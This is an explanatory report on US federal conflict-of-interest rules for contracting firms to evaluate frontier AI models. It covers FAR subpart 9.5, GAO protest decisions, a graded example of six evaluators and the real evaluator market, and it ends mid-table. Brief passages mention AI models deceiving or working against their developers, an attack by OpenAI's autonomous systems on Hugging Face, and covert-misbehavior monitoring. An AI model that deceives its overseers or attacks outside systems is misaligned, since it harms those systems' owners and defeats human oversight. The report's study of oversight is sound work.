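# Waivers and mitigation plans for conflicted contractors when few firms can evaluate frontier AI

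## What an organizational conflict is and which rules apply

In US government purchasing, an organizational conflict of interest (OCI) exists when a contractor's other work or interests may bias its work for the government or give it an unfair advantage in a competition. An OCI arises from the company's clients, owners, investments or products, unlike a personal conflict, which arises from an employee's own interests, such as shares they hold. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing, covers OCIs in subpart 9.5. The examples there concern submarines, rocket fuel and training courses, but the subpart also applies when an agency pays an outside firm to evaluate an AI model.

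Suppose an agency wants to know whether a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, could help an amateur break into a power company's network. The agency has nobody on staff who can run the test. One firm clearly can, because it has the engineers, the simulated networks and two years of practice on earlier models from the same developer. But it got that practice by working for the developer, which still provides a third of its revenue. The agency has to choose between this firm, which might not report a damaging result in full, and a weaker team, which might not find the result at all.

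Even an honest firm can favor a client when it evaluates a model. The firm has to decide how many attempts the model gets, how much effort to put into drawing out its abilities, what score counts as dangerous and how to word the finding. A client's interests can slightly influence each of these decisions.

### The three types

The definitions in FAR 2.101 treat a firm as conflicted if its other activities or relationships might keep it from giving impartial advice or otherwise impair its objectivity, or if they give it an unfair competitive advantage. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which decides protests against federal contract awards, sorted such conflicts into three types in *Aetna Government Health Plans*, a 1995 decision about a military health-care contract. The types are impaired objectivity, unequal access to information and biased ground rules, and procurement lawyers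 have used them ever since.

The codified rules, in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), never adopted those names. They rest on two principles, preventing roles that might bias a contractor's judgment and preventing unfair competitive advantage. Congress put the three names into a statute in December 2022. The fullest official definitions are in a proposed rule that has not taken effect, the Defense Department, General Services Administration and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

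Impaired objectivity, in that draft, means that a firm or its affiliate has financial or other interests, or an incentive, that may lead it to give the government less than impartial advice. The obvious frontier AI case is an evaluator that has the developer as a client. Because affiliates' interests count too, an evaluator has the same problem if its parent company rents computing power to the developer. The bias can also be against the developer, since a firm that sells its own model has a reason to mark down a rival's model when evaluating it.

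Unequal access to information arises when a firm's government work gives it non-public information that could help it win another contract. While testing a model for an agency, for example, an evaluator might learn which tests the agency plans to require next year and how much it expects to pay for them. If the evaluator then bids for that work, it will know things its competitors have to guess. DoD, GSA, and NASA do not, however, treat experience from earlier government work as an OCI by itself. They call the edge it gives a firm a "natural advantage."

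Serious model testing often needs access that the public does not have, so an evaluator that also builds models could learn a good deal from a competitor's unreleased system. A separate rule, FAR 9.505-4, requires a contractor that sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government to agree with those companies to protect it and to use it only for the purpose for which they supplied it. The contracting officer, who awards and manages the contract and must identify and resolve its OCIs, has to obtain copies of these agreements.

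Biased ground rules arise when a firm helps set the requirements of a competition it may then enter. For example, an agency might hire a company to write the safety tests any model must pass before the agency will buy it. If the company also sells a model, or the software that runs those tests, it can shape the requirement around its own product. DoD, GSA, and NASA point out that it might do so without meaning to. In a similar, old example from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a company that prepares the specifications for an information technology purchase should stay out of the first hardware competition that follows.

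Impaired objectivity is the most worrying type of conflict in evaluation work. Unequal access and biased ground rules mainly distort who wins a contract, and the winner may still do the job properly. Impaired objectivity damages the evaluator's judgment, which is most of what the agency is paying for. The agency is also poorly placed to notice the problem, because it hired the firm to do a test it lacked the skill to do itself. In a thin market, where very few firms can do the work, there may be no losing bidder to protest, so GAO may never review the award.

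### What the contracting officer has to do

FAR 9.504 requires the contracting officer to identify and evaluate potential OCIs in a planned purchase before asking for bids. The officer should get advice from counsel and help from technical specialists. For an AI evaluation, the specialists need to know the technology and the industry's business ties, such as who invests in whom and who resells whose model. If the purchase may involve a significant potential conflict, the officer recommends a way of resolving it to the head of the contracting activity, the senior official over the agency's buying office. The officer must avoid "unnecessary delays" and "excessive documentation", and needs to write up a formal judgment only when there is a substantive OCI issue.

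Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the contracting officer must award the contract to the apparent winner unless the officer finds a conflict of interest that cannot be avoided or mitigated. Before withholding the award, the officer must notify the firm, explain why, and give it a reasonable chance to respond. An agency therefore cannot reject an evaluator simply because its client list looks bad. If the officer finds that hiring the conflicted firm is still in the best interest of the United States, the officer requests a waiver, and the request and decision go into the contract file.

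The codified text does not define "avoid", "neutralize" or "mitigate", and in practice their meanings overlap. The examples below show the usual sense of each, and the other responses available to an agency.

| Response | What it could look like for an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Avoid | The agency designs the work so that the conflict does not arise, for instance by ordering tests with fixed scoring that leave the firm little to judge. |
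| Neutralize | The agency gives every bidder the non-public information that one bidder already holds. |
| Mitigate | The firm follows a mitigation plan, a written set of measures meant to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. |
| Limit future work | A contract clause bars the firm from taking the developer's business until a stated date or event. |
| Exclude | The agency withholds the award, after hearing the firm's answer. |
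| Waive | The agency head or a senior designee decides in writing that applying the rule in this case would not be in the government's interest. |

Limits on future work address bias as well as unfair competition, because a firm may favor companies it hopes to win as clients. An evaluator with no developer clients today could have this bias if its sales team is calling on every developer. FAR 9.507-2 requires the restriction to have a fixed and reasonable duration.

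FAR 9.505-3 deals specifically with evaluators. An agency may not award a contract for evaluating offers to a firm that will evaluate its own offers or a competitor's "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". This wording limits the rule's use for frontier AI in two ways. First, it covers only the evaluation of offers, meaning bids to sell the government something. That includes choosing which model to buy but not, at least in the ordinary sense, assessing whether a model already on the market is dangerous. Second, it covers only the firm's own offers and its competitors', so an evaluator that judges a paying client's model falls outside the literal text. Even where the rule applies, the agency may award the contract if proper safeguards are in place.

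That gap does not exempt the client-funded evaluator. The general rule in FAR 9.505 expressly extends to situations that the examples leave out, and contracting officers must examine each case on its own facts. FAR 9.502 also lists technical evaluations among the kinds of contracts where OCIs are more likely. In the FAR's closest example, a regulator hires a contractor to help build a system for license applications and to help process them. The agency should prohibit that contractor from consulting for any applicant during the work and for a reasonable period afterward. The match is imperfect because an agency that only wants information about a model is not licensing it, but in both cases one firm advises the government about companies that could also be paying it.

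The codified text does not specify how large or how recent a client must be before the conflict becomes significant. FAR 9.505 leaves that to "common sense, good judgment, and sound discretion".

### Which text is in force in December 2026

Two versions of Part 9 are in use. The codified subpart 9.5 remains in the FAR, in an edition effective March 13, 2026, but most contracting officers now work from replacement text that their agencies adopted through class deviations, which are standing permissions for a whole agency to depart from the FAR. The deviations are the first phase of the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul, a rewrite of the entire regulation under a 2025 executive order. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted them, according to *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), an alert from Wiley Rein, a law firm with a procurement practice. (The FAR Council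 is the group of agencies that writes the regulation.)

The Defense Department directed its contracting officers to use the revised Part 9 from February 17, 2026 (DoD, 2026). Under DoD's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, officers use the overhaul's definition of a term if there is one and the codified FAR 2.101 if there is not. For other agencies, the government's *FAR Overhaul* guidance page lists who has issued a deviation for each part. A firm bidding for evaluation work should read the buying agency's Part 9 before relying on the codified wording.

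Separately from the overhaul, Congress has ordered new OCI rules, which are well overdue. The three agencies had proposed a full revision in April 2011 but withdrew it in March 2021. The Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act, enacted on December 27, 2022, gave the FAR Council 18 months to define the three types of conflict, give examples involving public, private, domestic and foreign relationships, and supply standard provisions and clauses that agencies can tailor. The Council missed that deadline, and the proposed rule came out on January 15, 2025, with comments due in March.

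The draft would move the OCI rules from Part 9 to a new subpart 3.12, next to the rules on personal conflicts. Two of its changes would matter a great deal to AI evaluators.

One difference is disclosure. The codified rules tell officers to look for information about a firm first inside the government and in other readily available sources, such as trade journals and business directories. Those sources are a poor way to learn about a private testing contract between an evaluator and a developer. Under the draft's standard provision, a bidder would have to disclose all relevant information about any OCI, and the contracting officer could list in advance the clients or industry relationships that cause concern, including developers by name. Another clause would require the contractor to report conflicts that arise after award, such as when an evaluator signs a developer as a client halfway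 through the contract.

The other change would let an officer accept a risk from impaired objectivity. DoD, GSA, and NASA write that existing case law requires the officer to determine that a conflict has been adequately mitigated. Their draft would let the officer accept the risk without determining that. Their explanation describes the standard for accepting a risk in two ways that do not quite agree. In one passage, the officer considers whether the expected benefit of using the firm outweighs some or all of the risk, and whether the risk is manageable. In another, the risk to performance has to be low. The difference is large when few firms can do the work. If only one firm can do the evaluation, the benefit of hiring it may outweigh even a serious risk of bias, and the officer could proceed without a waiver under the first, looser standard. The draft would allow but not require agencies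 to reserve such decisions for someone more senior.

None of this is in force. The FAR Council left the OCI proposal out of the overhaul text for Part 3 that it issued in September 2025 and assigned it to a separate rulemaking, according to the law firm Schwabe's summary, *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*. A regulatory agenda in the Federal Register (2025) still listed the OCI case later that month. On July 20, 2026, four senators complained in a letter to Kevin Rhodes, the head of the White House office for procurement policy, that the rule was unfinished two years after the deadline (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). They asked for a timeline and a list of the remaining review steps, and argued that agencies "should know whether federal contractors' outside business interests might conflict" with their government work.

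The overhaul itself has moved faster. In June, the White House budget office, OMB (2026), announced that the formal rulemaking had begun and that it planned to review the rules at least every four years. A second group of proposals followed on September 18, including FAR Case 2026-011, which covers Parts 9, 27 and 47. Part 9 contains subpart 9.5. The comment period lasted 31 days and ended on October 19, which Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) called tight for a rewrite of this breadth. Wiley Rein notes that the proposals give no date for final rules, though the short comment period suggests that the Council wants to move quickly. No final version of Part 9 appears to have been issued by early December. When one is, it could renumber or reword the provisions that lawyers now cite.

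Rhodes has changed roles, but Federal News Network's *In ‘unusual arrangement,’ Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026) reported in October that Rhodes was staying on in a limited capacity to help finish the overhaul. This is a weak reason to expect the general rewrite to arrive before the OCI rule.

### Where the rules stop

Subpart 9.5 applies to contracts. Under FAR 9.502, it covers every kind of acquisition and both nonprofit and commercial contractors, so being a charity does not exempt an evaluator. The main exception is for purchases covered by an agency's own OCI statute.

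The January 2025 draft would be narrower, exempting purchases of commercial products and purchases below the simplified acquisition threshold, the dollar limit under which agencies use lighter procedures. Its clauses also would not apply to subcontracts for commercial products or services. The subcontract exemption could matter for AI because a large consultancy might win the contract and hire a specialist firm to do the testing. If the specialist's work counts as a commercial service, the duty to report new conflicts would bind the consultancy but not the firm whose judgment the agency is relying on.

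Much government work on AI evaluation does not involve a procurement contract at all. The dividing line is whether the agency is buying a service for its own use:

- A grant or cooperative agreement supports research for a public purpose, such as developing better tests, and falls outside the FAR.
- A cooperative research and development agreement lets a federal laboratory share staff, equipment and results with a company without paying it. Federal law keeps such agreements separate from procurement contracts.
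- Other transactions are flexible agreements that Congress allows certain agencies, above all the Defense Department, to use for research and prototypes. They are generally exempt from the FAR as well.
- A voluntary agreement may involve no purchase. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to new models for testing.

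A careful agency would still write conflict terms into any of these arrangements, but subpart 9.5 does not require it to. The arrangements can also overlap with procurement. If a government testing center gets access to a model under a voluntary agreement and then pays an outside firm to help run the tests, the payment is a procurement, and the OCI rules apply to that firm.

The rules do not cover auditors that developers hire. A firm that a developer pays to evaluate its model has about as direct a conflict as possible, but no contracting officer reviews it because no agency is buying anything. The private contract becomes relevant under subpart 9.5 only if the firm later seeks government evaluation work, when the officer must weigh it along with the firm's other interests. An agency short of money or time might rely on the developer's commissioned report instead of buying its own evaluation.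 It would then be using a conflicted firm's judgment without an OCI review, mitigation plan or waiver.

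## Identifying the conflict and judging how serious it is

Once an agency decides to buy an evaluation, the contracting officer has to find out which bidders have a conflict and how serious it is. The codified rules require this but, as DoD, GSA, and NASA concede, offer "not many specific procedures" for doing it. The three agencies' 2025 draft supplies some. The draft is not in force, but an officer can use it as a checklist because the codified rules leave the method open.

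### Matching tasks to interests

The officer starts by listing every task in the contract that needs judgment. DoD, GSA, and NASA include analysis, evaluation, planning, making recommendations and preparing requirements in this group. "Evaluation" would cover an entire AI testing contract, so the officer needs to separately list steps such as choosing the tests and scoring unclear answers. Asking a fixed set of questions and checking the answers against a key needs little judgment, but choosing the questions needs more.

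Next, the officer lists the interests of each bidder and its affiliates: clients, owners, investments, products, resale deals and business they are trying to win. For AI firms, the list should also include free computing credits and early access to models, which a bidder might not think of as income. Under the draft, the officer may rely on a bidder's own disclosure unless other information conflicts with it. An officer who suspects a gap can ask the bidder for more information or check other sources, such as its website and shareholder reports.

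The officer then pairs each task with each interest and asks whether the result of the task could help or hurt that interest. *Protests Based on Impaired Objectivity Organizational Conflict of Interests* (2026), by the law firm Ward & Berry, points out that a firm may lack objectivity because its advice could make its competitors lose, so the officer must also consider harm to competitors. If the answer is no for every pair, the officer notes that in the file and moves on.

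For the pairs that remain, the officer grades the likelihood of bias and the harm it would do, though there is no formula for combining the two. Likelihood depends on how much room the task leaves for judgment, and on how directly and heavily the result would affect the firm. Harm depends on what the agency would do with a wrong answer, and on whether the conflict affects the whole contract or comes up only once or twice.

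Grading likelihood does not require the officer to judge a contractor's honesty, because under the draft the possibility of bad faith is not a basis for finding a conflict. The officer may consider a firm's professional standards and internal conflict rules, but DoD, GSA, and NASA would not accept these alone as mitigation.

Their list of factors also includes the agency's oversight and the firm's proposed mitigation plan. It seems better to leave both out of the initial grade of the conflict's seriousness, because an officer who counts a plan's benefits from the start may never see how much the plan has to accomplish.

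### Hard facts and the officer's discretion

To find a conflict, the officer needs "hard facts", meaning concrete evidence that a conflict exists or could arise. The leading case is *Turner Construction Co., Inc. v. United States* (2011), from the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears disputes over federal contract awards. The Army had awarded Turner a $333 million contract to build a hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia. AECOM, which owned one of the Army's design consultants, held on-and-off merger talks with Turner's design subcontractor during the competition, and the two merged shortly after the award. The losing bidders protested, and GAO concluded that the subcontractor could have received inside information through AECOM. It recommended a new competition without Turner.

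After the protests came in, the contracting officer investigated, collected 42 declarations and wrote a 150-page report. The officer identified the information AECOM might have seen and found that it had no competitive value and that every remaining bidder had also received it. The Federal Circuit agreed with the trial court that GAO's recommendation was irrational. GAO had only inferred that some unnamed employees might have had access to some unidentified information.

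The standard does not require proof that anyone behaved badly, because the court accepted that hard facts may show a potential conflict. An evaluator's signed contract with a developer should therefore meet the standard even if all of the evaluator's reports have been fair, but a rumor that the two companies' founders are friends would not.

A conflict is harder to judge when the evaluator is still negotiating for the developer's business. The trial court in *Turner* looked for a direct financial benefit rather than an "attenuated or potential" one, which suggests giving unsigned deals little weight. But *Turner* concerned unfair advantage in a competition. When the concern is biased judgment, the hope of winning a client also matters, and serious negotiations are evidence of that hope.

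*Turner* is less helpful on how serious a conflict has to be. Officers must resolve a potential conflict before award only if it is "significant", which the court defined as giving a bidder a substantial and unfair advantage in information. That definition fits leaked bid documents, but it does not help an officer decide when a client's money makes an evaluator's judgment too unreliable to use.

Contracting officers have wide discretion in identifying conflicts and judging how serious they are. *Axiom Resource Management, Inc. v. United States* (Federal Circuit, 2009) involved a Lockheed Martin company that had won a contract to support the managers of TRICARE, the military health program. A competitor protested three times. The contracting officer concluded that Lockheed's access to inside information could become a problem if it later bid to provide health care under the program. The officer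 accepted Lockheed's mitigation plan and barred it from bidding for that work.

GAO upheld the award in *Axiom Resource Management, Inc* (2007), noting that the agency had reviewed both existing and future contracts. The trial court then blocked the contract because it found the mitigation inadequate. The Federal Circuit reversed, holding that the trial court should have asked only whether the contracting officer's decision was arbitrary and capricious. Under that test, a court checks whether the officer's decision has a coherent and reasonable explanation and does not decide the matter afresh.

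After the two rulings, Michael McGill, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, expected fewer protests of this kind to succeed, according to *GAO, Courts Give Agencies More Flexibility in OCI Rulings*. Some still succeeded. Inside Government Contracts' *GAO Sustains Organizational Conflict of Interest Protest of Veterans Affairs Task Order* (2016) describes a case in which the Department of Veterans Affairs had not adequately considered the winner's related work under the same program. GAO defers to an officer's reasoning, but the officer must first provide it.

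### Three analyses that GAO rejected

GAO sustained three protests over impaired objectivity between June and December 2025. Ward & Berry call this an increasingly successful ground for protest, but three wins are weak evidence of a trend without a count of the losses. The decisions are more useful as a guide to what an officer's analysis must contain.

GAO's *DirectViz Solutions, LLC* (2025) concerned the Army's choice of Peraton, at about $225 million, to provide cybersecurity services at the Global Cyber Center, a unit under Army Cyber Command. Peraton already supported the command, which is the headquarters responsible for the Army's cyber operations, by helping write the center's procedures and reviewing vulnerabilities and outages. With both roles, Peraton would be reviewing its own work, so it could write procedures to suit itself and report favorably on its own performance.

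The contracting officer investigated twice and found no conflict either time, relying on brief statements from Army officials, Peraton's own answers and the fact that government staff approved what contractors produced. Neither investigation compared the work statements of the two contracts. Peraton had said that government personnel were responsible for intelligence support to the cyber centers, but its contract assigned that job to the contractor. GAO also held that government approval does not by itself remove the risk, because the advice officials approve may already be biased.

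GAO's *Castro & Company, LLC* (2025) concerned a much smaller purchase, about $1.8 million of accounting support for the Federal Election Commission. The winner, Contracts Management Enterprises, already supplied a contract specialist who assisted the contracting officer running the competition. The officer saw a possible conflict, kept the specialist away from the bids and had all bids sent to a single email account.

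These steps protected information, but the protester was worried that once the contract began, the company could do the accounting work while also helping the office that ordered and paid for it. The Commission could not produce any record of having considered this, either before the award or after the protest. GAO said that, at a minimum, the officer must consider the firm's work under both contracts, for instance by examining the two statements of work, and must document having done so.

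This looks stricter than *Turner*, where the Federal Circuit held that the FAR does not require a written preliminary analysis. The practical difference is small because GAO also accepts an investigation that an agency carries out after a protest, but the Commission had not done one. Inside Government Contracts advises bidders to name each conflict by type in their mitigation plans and supply the facts the officer needs.

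The third case involved two companies with the same owner. In GAO's *Solutions71, LLC* (2025), the Air Force had chosen DDC IT Services to maintain its mapping software for about $18 million. A sister company, Diné Source, already advised the Air Force on the same program. The Air Force considered only one of Diné Source's tasks, testing DDC IT's code, and was satisfied because the tests used standard parameters and the government had the final say. It did not consider that Diné Source also tracked how changes to the program were working and recommended adjustments that could affect DDC IT's work.

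Solutions71 lost on its two other claims. A former Air Force employee had received the firm's 2022 proposal and later helped write DDC IT's bid, but the proposal covered a different kind of work and would have been little help. Diné Source staff had attended meetings about the program and advised on the qualifications bidders would need, but Solutions71 had no hard facts showing that they passed anything to DDC IT's bid team. Peraton's challenger had failed on similar claims for the same reason.

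Impaired objectivity is easier to establish than unequal access to information. The wording of two contracts can be enough to show that a firm would be judging work in which it has an interest. To prove unequal access, a protester needs evidence of who had which information and whether it was useful.

In all three cases, GAO recommended that the agency properly analyze the possible conflict, document the result and, if there was a conflict, either address it or consider a waiver. It did not recommend excluding the winner in any of them. It also recommended that the agencies pay the protesters' costs. The Election Commission had made other mistakes in comparing the bids, so GAO told it to reevaluate Castro's bid and choose again.

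Peraton and the others held two government contracts, and the government had the text of both. An AI evaluator's other contract would probably be with a developer, so the officer would need to see that private contract to compare the work statements. The officer should ask for it, or at least for a description of the tasks, the payments and any right the developer has to review or block findings. If a confidentiality clause prevents the evaluator from answering, the officer has a reason to grade the conflict more cautiously.

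### Grading six possible evaluators

Suppose an agency plans a $12 million evaluation of a frontier model made by Developer X. The work has five test areas, numbered 1 to 5, each worth $2.4 million. A finding that the model has dangerous abilities would cost X sales. Six organizations could do some or all of the work:

- Firm A earns 30% of its revenue from X and can cover all five areas.
- Firm B develops a rival model and can cover all five.
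- Firm C resells X's model and can cover all five.
- Nonprofit D receives free computing credits from X and can cover all five.
- Research center E is government-funded, has no ties to X and can cover areas 1 to 3.
- Firm F is small, has no ties to X and can cover area 4.

Every area involves much the same judgments. For four of these judgments, the table below shows what Firm A could do to please its client and what Firm B could do to damage its rival.

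| Task | How Firm A could favor X | How Firm B could disfavor X |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the tests | Pick dangerous tasks that the model is unlikely to manage | Pick tasks that exploit the model's known weaknesses |
| Drawing out abilities | Stop after a few failed attempts | Keep trying long after a realistic attacker would give up |
| Scoring unclear answers | Count a partial success as a failure | Count a partial success as a full one |
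| Wording the finding | Stress the limits of what the model did | Stress the worst case |

An honest evaluator might make any of these choices for good reasons, so the officer assesses how strong the incentive is without waiting for evidence of bad work.

The next table grades each organization before any safeguards. The harm column assumes that the organization does all the work it can cover.

| Organization | Likely direction of bias | Likelihood | Harm | Overall conflict |
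|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Toward X | High | High | Severe |
| Firm B | Usually against X | High | Medium | Serious |
| Firm C | Toward X | High | High | Severe |
| Nonprofit D | Toward X | Medium | High | Moderate to serious |
| Center E | None identified | Low | Not graded | None found |
| Firm F | None identified | Low | Not graded | None found |

The FAR has no revenue threshold, so the 30% of revenue that Firm A gets from X does not automatically determine its grade. The officer should ask how losing X's business would affect the firm. If Firm A takes in $40 million a year, X pays it $12 million of that, as much as the whole government contract is worth.

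Firm C's interest is more direct than Firm A's because a bad report would reduce Firm C's sales without X doing anything, whereas X would have to decide to punish Firm A. Firm C's conflict could be graded less serious if resales turned out to be a trivial part of its business.

Nonprofit D could still have a serious conflict even though it has no shareholders and gets no cash from X, because its research uses credits that X provides. The officer needs to know how much of that research depends on the credits, whether X can withdraw them at will, and whether another supplier would replace them. If D could not operate without them, its conflict would be about as serious as Firm A's.

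Firm B would profit from an unfavorable result, while the agency is paying for an accurate one. This conflict is the least obvious of the cases because Firm B owes X nothing and has good reason to look hard for faults, which an agency might even welcome. In their first example of impaired objectivity, DoD, GSA, and NASA treat a contractor that reviews a competitor's products the same as one that reviews its own or an affiliate's.

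A rival's bias could make it too harsh or too lenient. If the agency will later apply the same standard to Firm B's own model, the firm may prefer a lenient one and might go easy on X's model wherever the two have the same weakness. The agency therefore cannot discount Firm B's findings as too harsh, or assume that hiring Firms A and B together would cancel out their biases.

The harm grade for Firm B is lower because an exaggerated danger is easier to catch than a missed one. If Firm B reports that the model can break into a power company's network, the agency can ask it to repeat the demonstration. But if Firm A stops testing too soon and reports that the model cannot, the agency has no demonstration to check. Firm B's grade would rise to high if the agency meant to use the results to choose between X's model and Firm B's own.

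## Checking whether capable, unconflicted evaluators are really scarce

In the example, every organization that can do the whole evaluation has a conflict, and the two without a conflict can each do only part of it. If the real market looks like this, a strict rule would exclude the most capable evaluators. Conflicted bidders have an incentive to make this thin-market argument. The contracting officer should test it before choosing a remedy, because a shortage that the agency created is a weak reason to accept a biased evaluator.

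### Why skill and conflict tend to come together

To evaluate a frontier model, an organization needs access to the model, computing power, experienced staff and, for some tests, security clearances. Developers control access almost completely. Independent auditors typically get only public APIs, which let any customer send questions to a model, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. They rarely see training data or model code. As Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, how much access a developer grants largely determines which methods an evaluator can use.

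Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, goes further in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), arguing that even testing a finished model before release is not enough. The paper's main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. Apollo concludes that outside testers need the same access as employees. Apollo does this kind of work and would gain from the change, but its point about timing is sound.

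Developers often supply the computing power too, since an outside team usually has to run an unreleased model on the developer's machines. Many people who can draw out a model's hidden abilities learned how at a developer or while testing for one. Manuals are a poor substitute for them because the methods are still unsettled. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the state of the science as well as evaluators' independence.

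Clearances fit the argument less well. A company can get a clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared contractor sponsors it, so the government largely decides how many evaluators have one.

The strongest version of the thin-market argument is that each job for a developer makes an evaluator both more skilled and more conflicted, because the evaluator has more to lose by offending the developer. An agency that waits for an equally skilled firm that has never worked for a developer may wait indefinitely, and a less skilled team may miss a dangerous capability.

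### Government bodies and public laboratories

The officer should start by counting evaluators inside the government, since a public body has no shareholders and usually no paying clients among developers. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its predecessor, US AISI, worked with UK AISI to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the model's safeguards. So two years ago, two governments could run serious tests in four areas, though on a far weaker model than today's.

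CAISI depends on developers for voluntary access, but not for income. Its current capacity is harder to judge. Transformer's April 2026 newsletter issue, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, criticizes government evaluations in its title and mentions reports that Chris Fall would become CAISI's director, but both are weak evidence of what CAISI can do. The officer can ask CAISI which tests it could run and when.

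The rest of NIST offers little help in evaluating dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, which tests models that developers volunteer, using data that NIST keeps secret. Bennet (2026), in *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*, reports that the first phase has three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and will accept very few additional models.

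National laboratories and other federally funded research centers look more promising. The codified FAR 35.017 requires such a center to be free of OCIs and to disclose its affairs fully to its sponsoring agency. The laboratories also have cleared staff and classified knowledge, especially about nuclear weapons, that private evaluators generally lack. But they have some ties to developers. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to provide its reasoning models to the national laboratories, and Anthropic has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees three of them, on testing what Claude reveals about nuclear weapons. Using a developer's model for research gives a laboratory a weaker interest in the developer than reselling the model would, but the officer should ask whether the laboratory gets it free or at a discount.

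Anyone who counts only the bids received will also overlook research centers. The codified FAR generally bars these centers from competing with private firms for an agency's contracts, so an officer usually has to arrange the work through the center's sponsor.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best-known government evaluator abroad, but a US agency would be more likely to ask it to share results than to hire it. The agency could also ask other governments, since the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan and the European Union. These governments have shortages too, and a UK AISI page describes a French institute's advice on what to test first when time, computing power, access and expertise are limited.

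### Nonprofits and companies

Developers have used a fairly small group of private evaluators. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named three independent laboratories that had helped test its o3 model: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, a commercial security firm since renamed Irregular. OpenAI says outside tests of its next major model, GPT-5, covered long autonomous tasks, deception, planning of laboratory work and cyberattacks. So the skills exist outside the developers, but any list of OpenAI's past testers will consist of organizations with a tie to OpenAI.

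METR is a nonprofit with connections to nearly every large developer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models. METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they have given it free access and computing credits. Working with four rivals makes METR less dependent on any one of them, but it would still lose much of its work if they all stopped giving it access.

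Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR works from a shared research center, Constellation, that hosts some developers' staff. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the rules for financial auditors, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Friendships mainly create personal conflicts, not OCIs. The shared office is an organizational tie, though a much weaker one than a fee.

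METR has nevertheless criticized its hosts in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed, based on other evidence, that the risk was very low. The review shows that METR will publicly criticize a developer's reasoning, but it is weaker evidence of what METR would do if a finding threatened a major product, since METR agreed with Anthropic on the most important conclusion.

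Apollo Research has a closer working relationship with OpenAI. Apollo's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that included checkpoints, or saved versions, from before its release. The two organizations have also jointly tested OpenAI's methods for preventing covert misbehavior, so Apollo would be judging a project it took part in if an agency asked it whether those methods worked. Apollo also offers a monitoring product, Watcher, and an officer would want to know whether any developer buys it.

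Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has ties to two competing developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI later considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down, which Mowshowitz treats as a good sign about Goodfire's motives. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but the officer would still need to know whether Anthropic kept its shares and whether any talks with OpenAI might resume.

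Large consultancies have the staff and clearances to take on federal work quickly, but they also often do the most business with developers. Accenture is one of Anthropic's outside evaluators. It also announced a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 and planned to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude, so it looks much like Firm C, the reseller in the example.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, is not taking payment from OpenAI for its current project there, and SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is another of Anthropic's evaluators. But evaluators can also be tied to AI companies through donors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links among AI companies, their billionaire investors, the investors' charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators. Bak-Coleman reports that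 investors in AI companies fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move among all three. One METR board member, for example, used to be METR's chief operating officer and was also a founding advisor at Transluce. Bak-Coleman compares this to oil companies funding a charity that funds a group that inspects oil companies.

The comparison is useful, but a contracting officer could not exclude a firm based on it. Bak-Coleman drew the map with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report errors. The map shows connections but not how much of an evaluator's budget each one provides. A donor with a small holding in a developer and no say over the evaluator's work creates only a remote interest, like the "attenuated" benefits that the trial court discounted in *Turner*. If a single donor supplied most of an evaluator's budget and had a fortune in the developer's shares, the interest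 would be concrete enough to grade.

### Embedded evaluators in autumn 2026

The best recent evidence about the market comes from embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to hosting such teams, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised them "employee-like access".

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun work. It also said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A month later, OpenAI named four organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the main terms from the hosts' and evaluators' announcements, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards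 Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Evaluator and host | Work | Limits |
|---|---|---|
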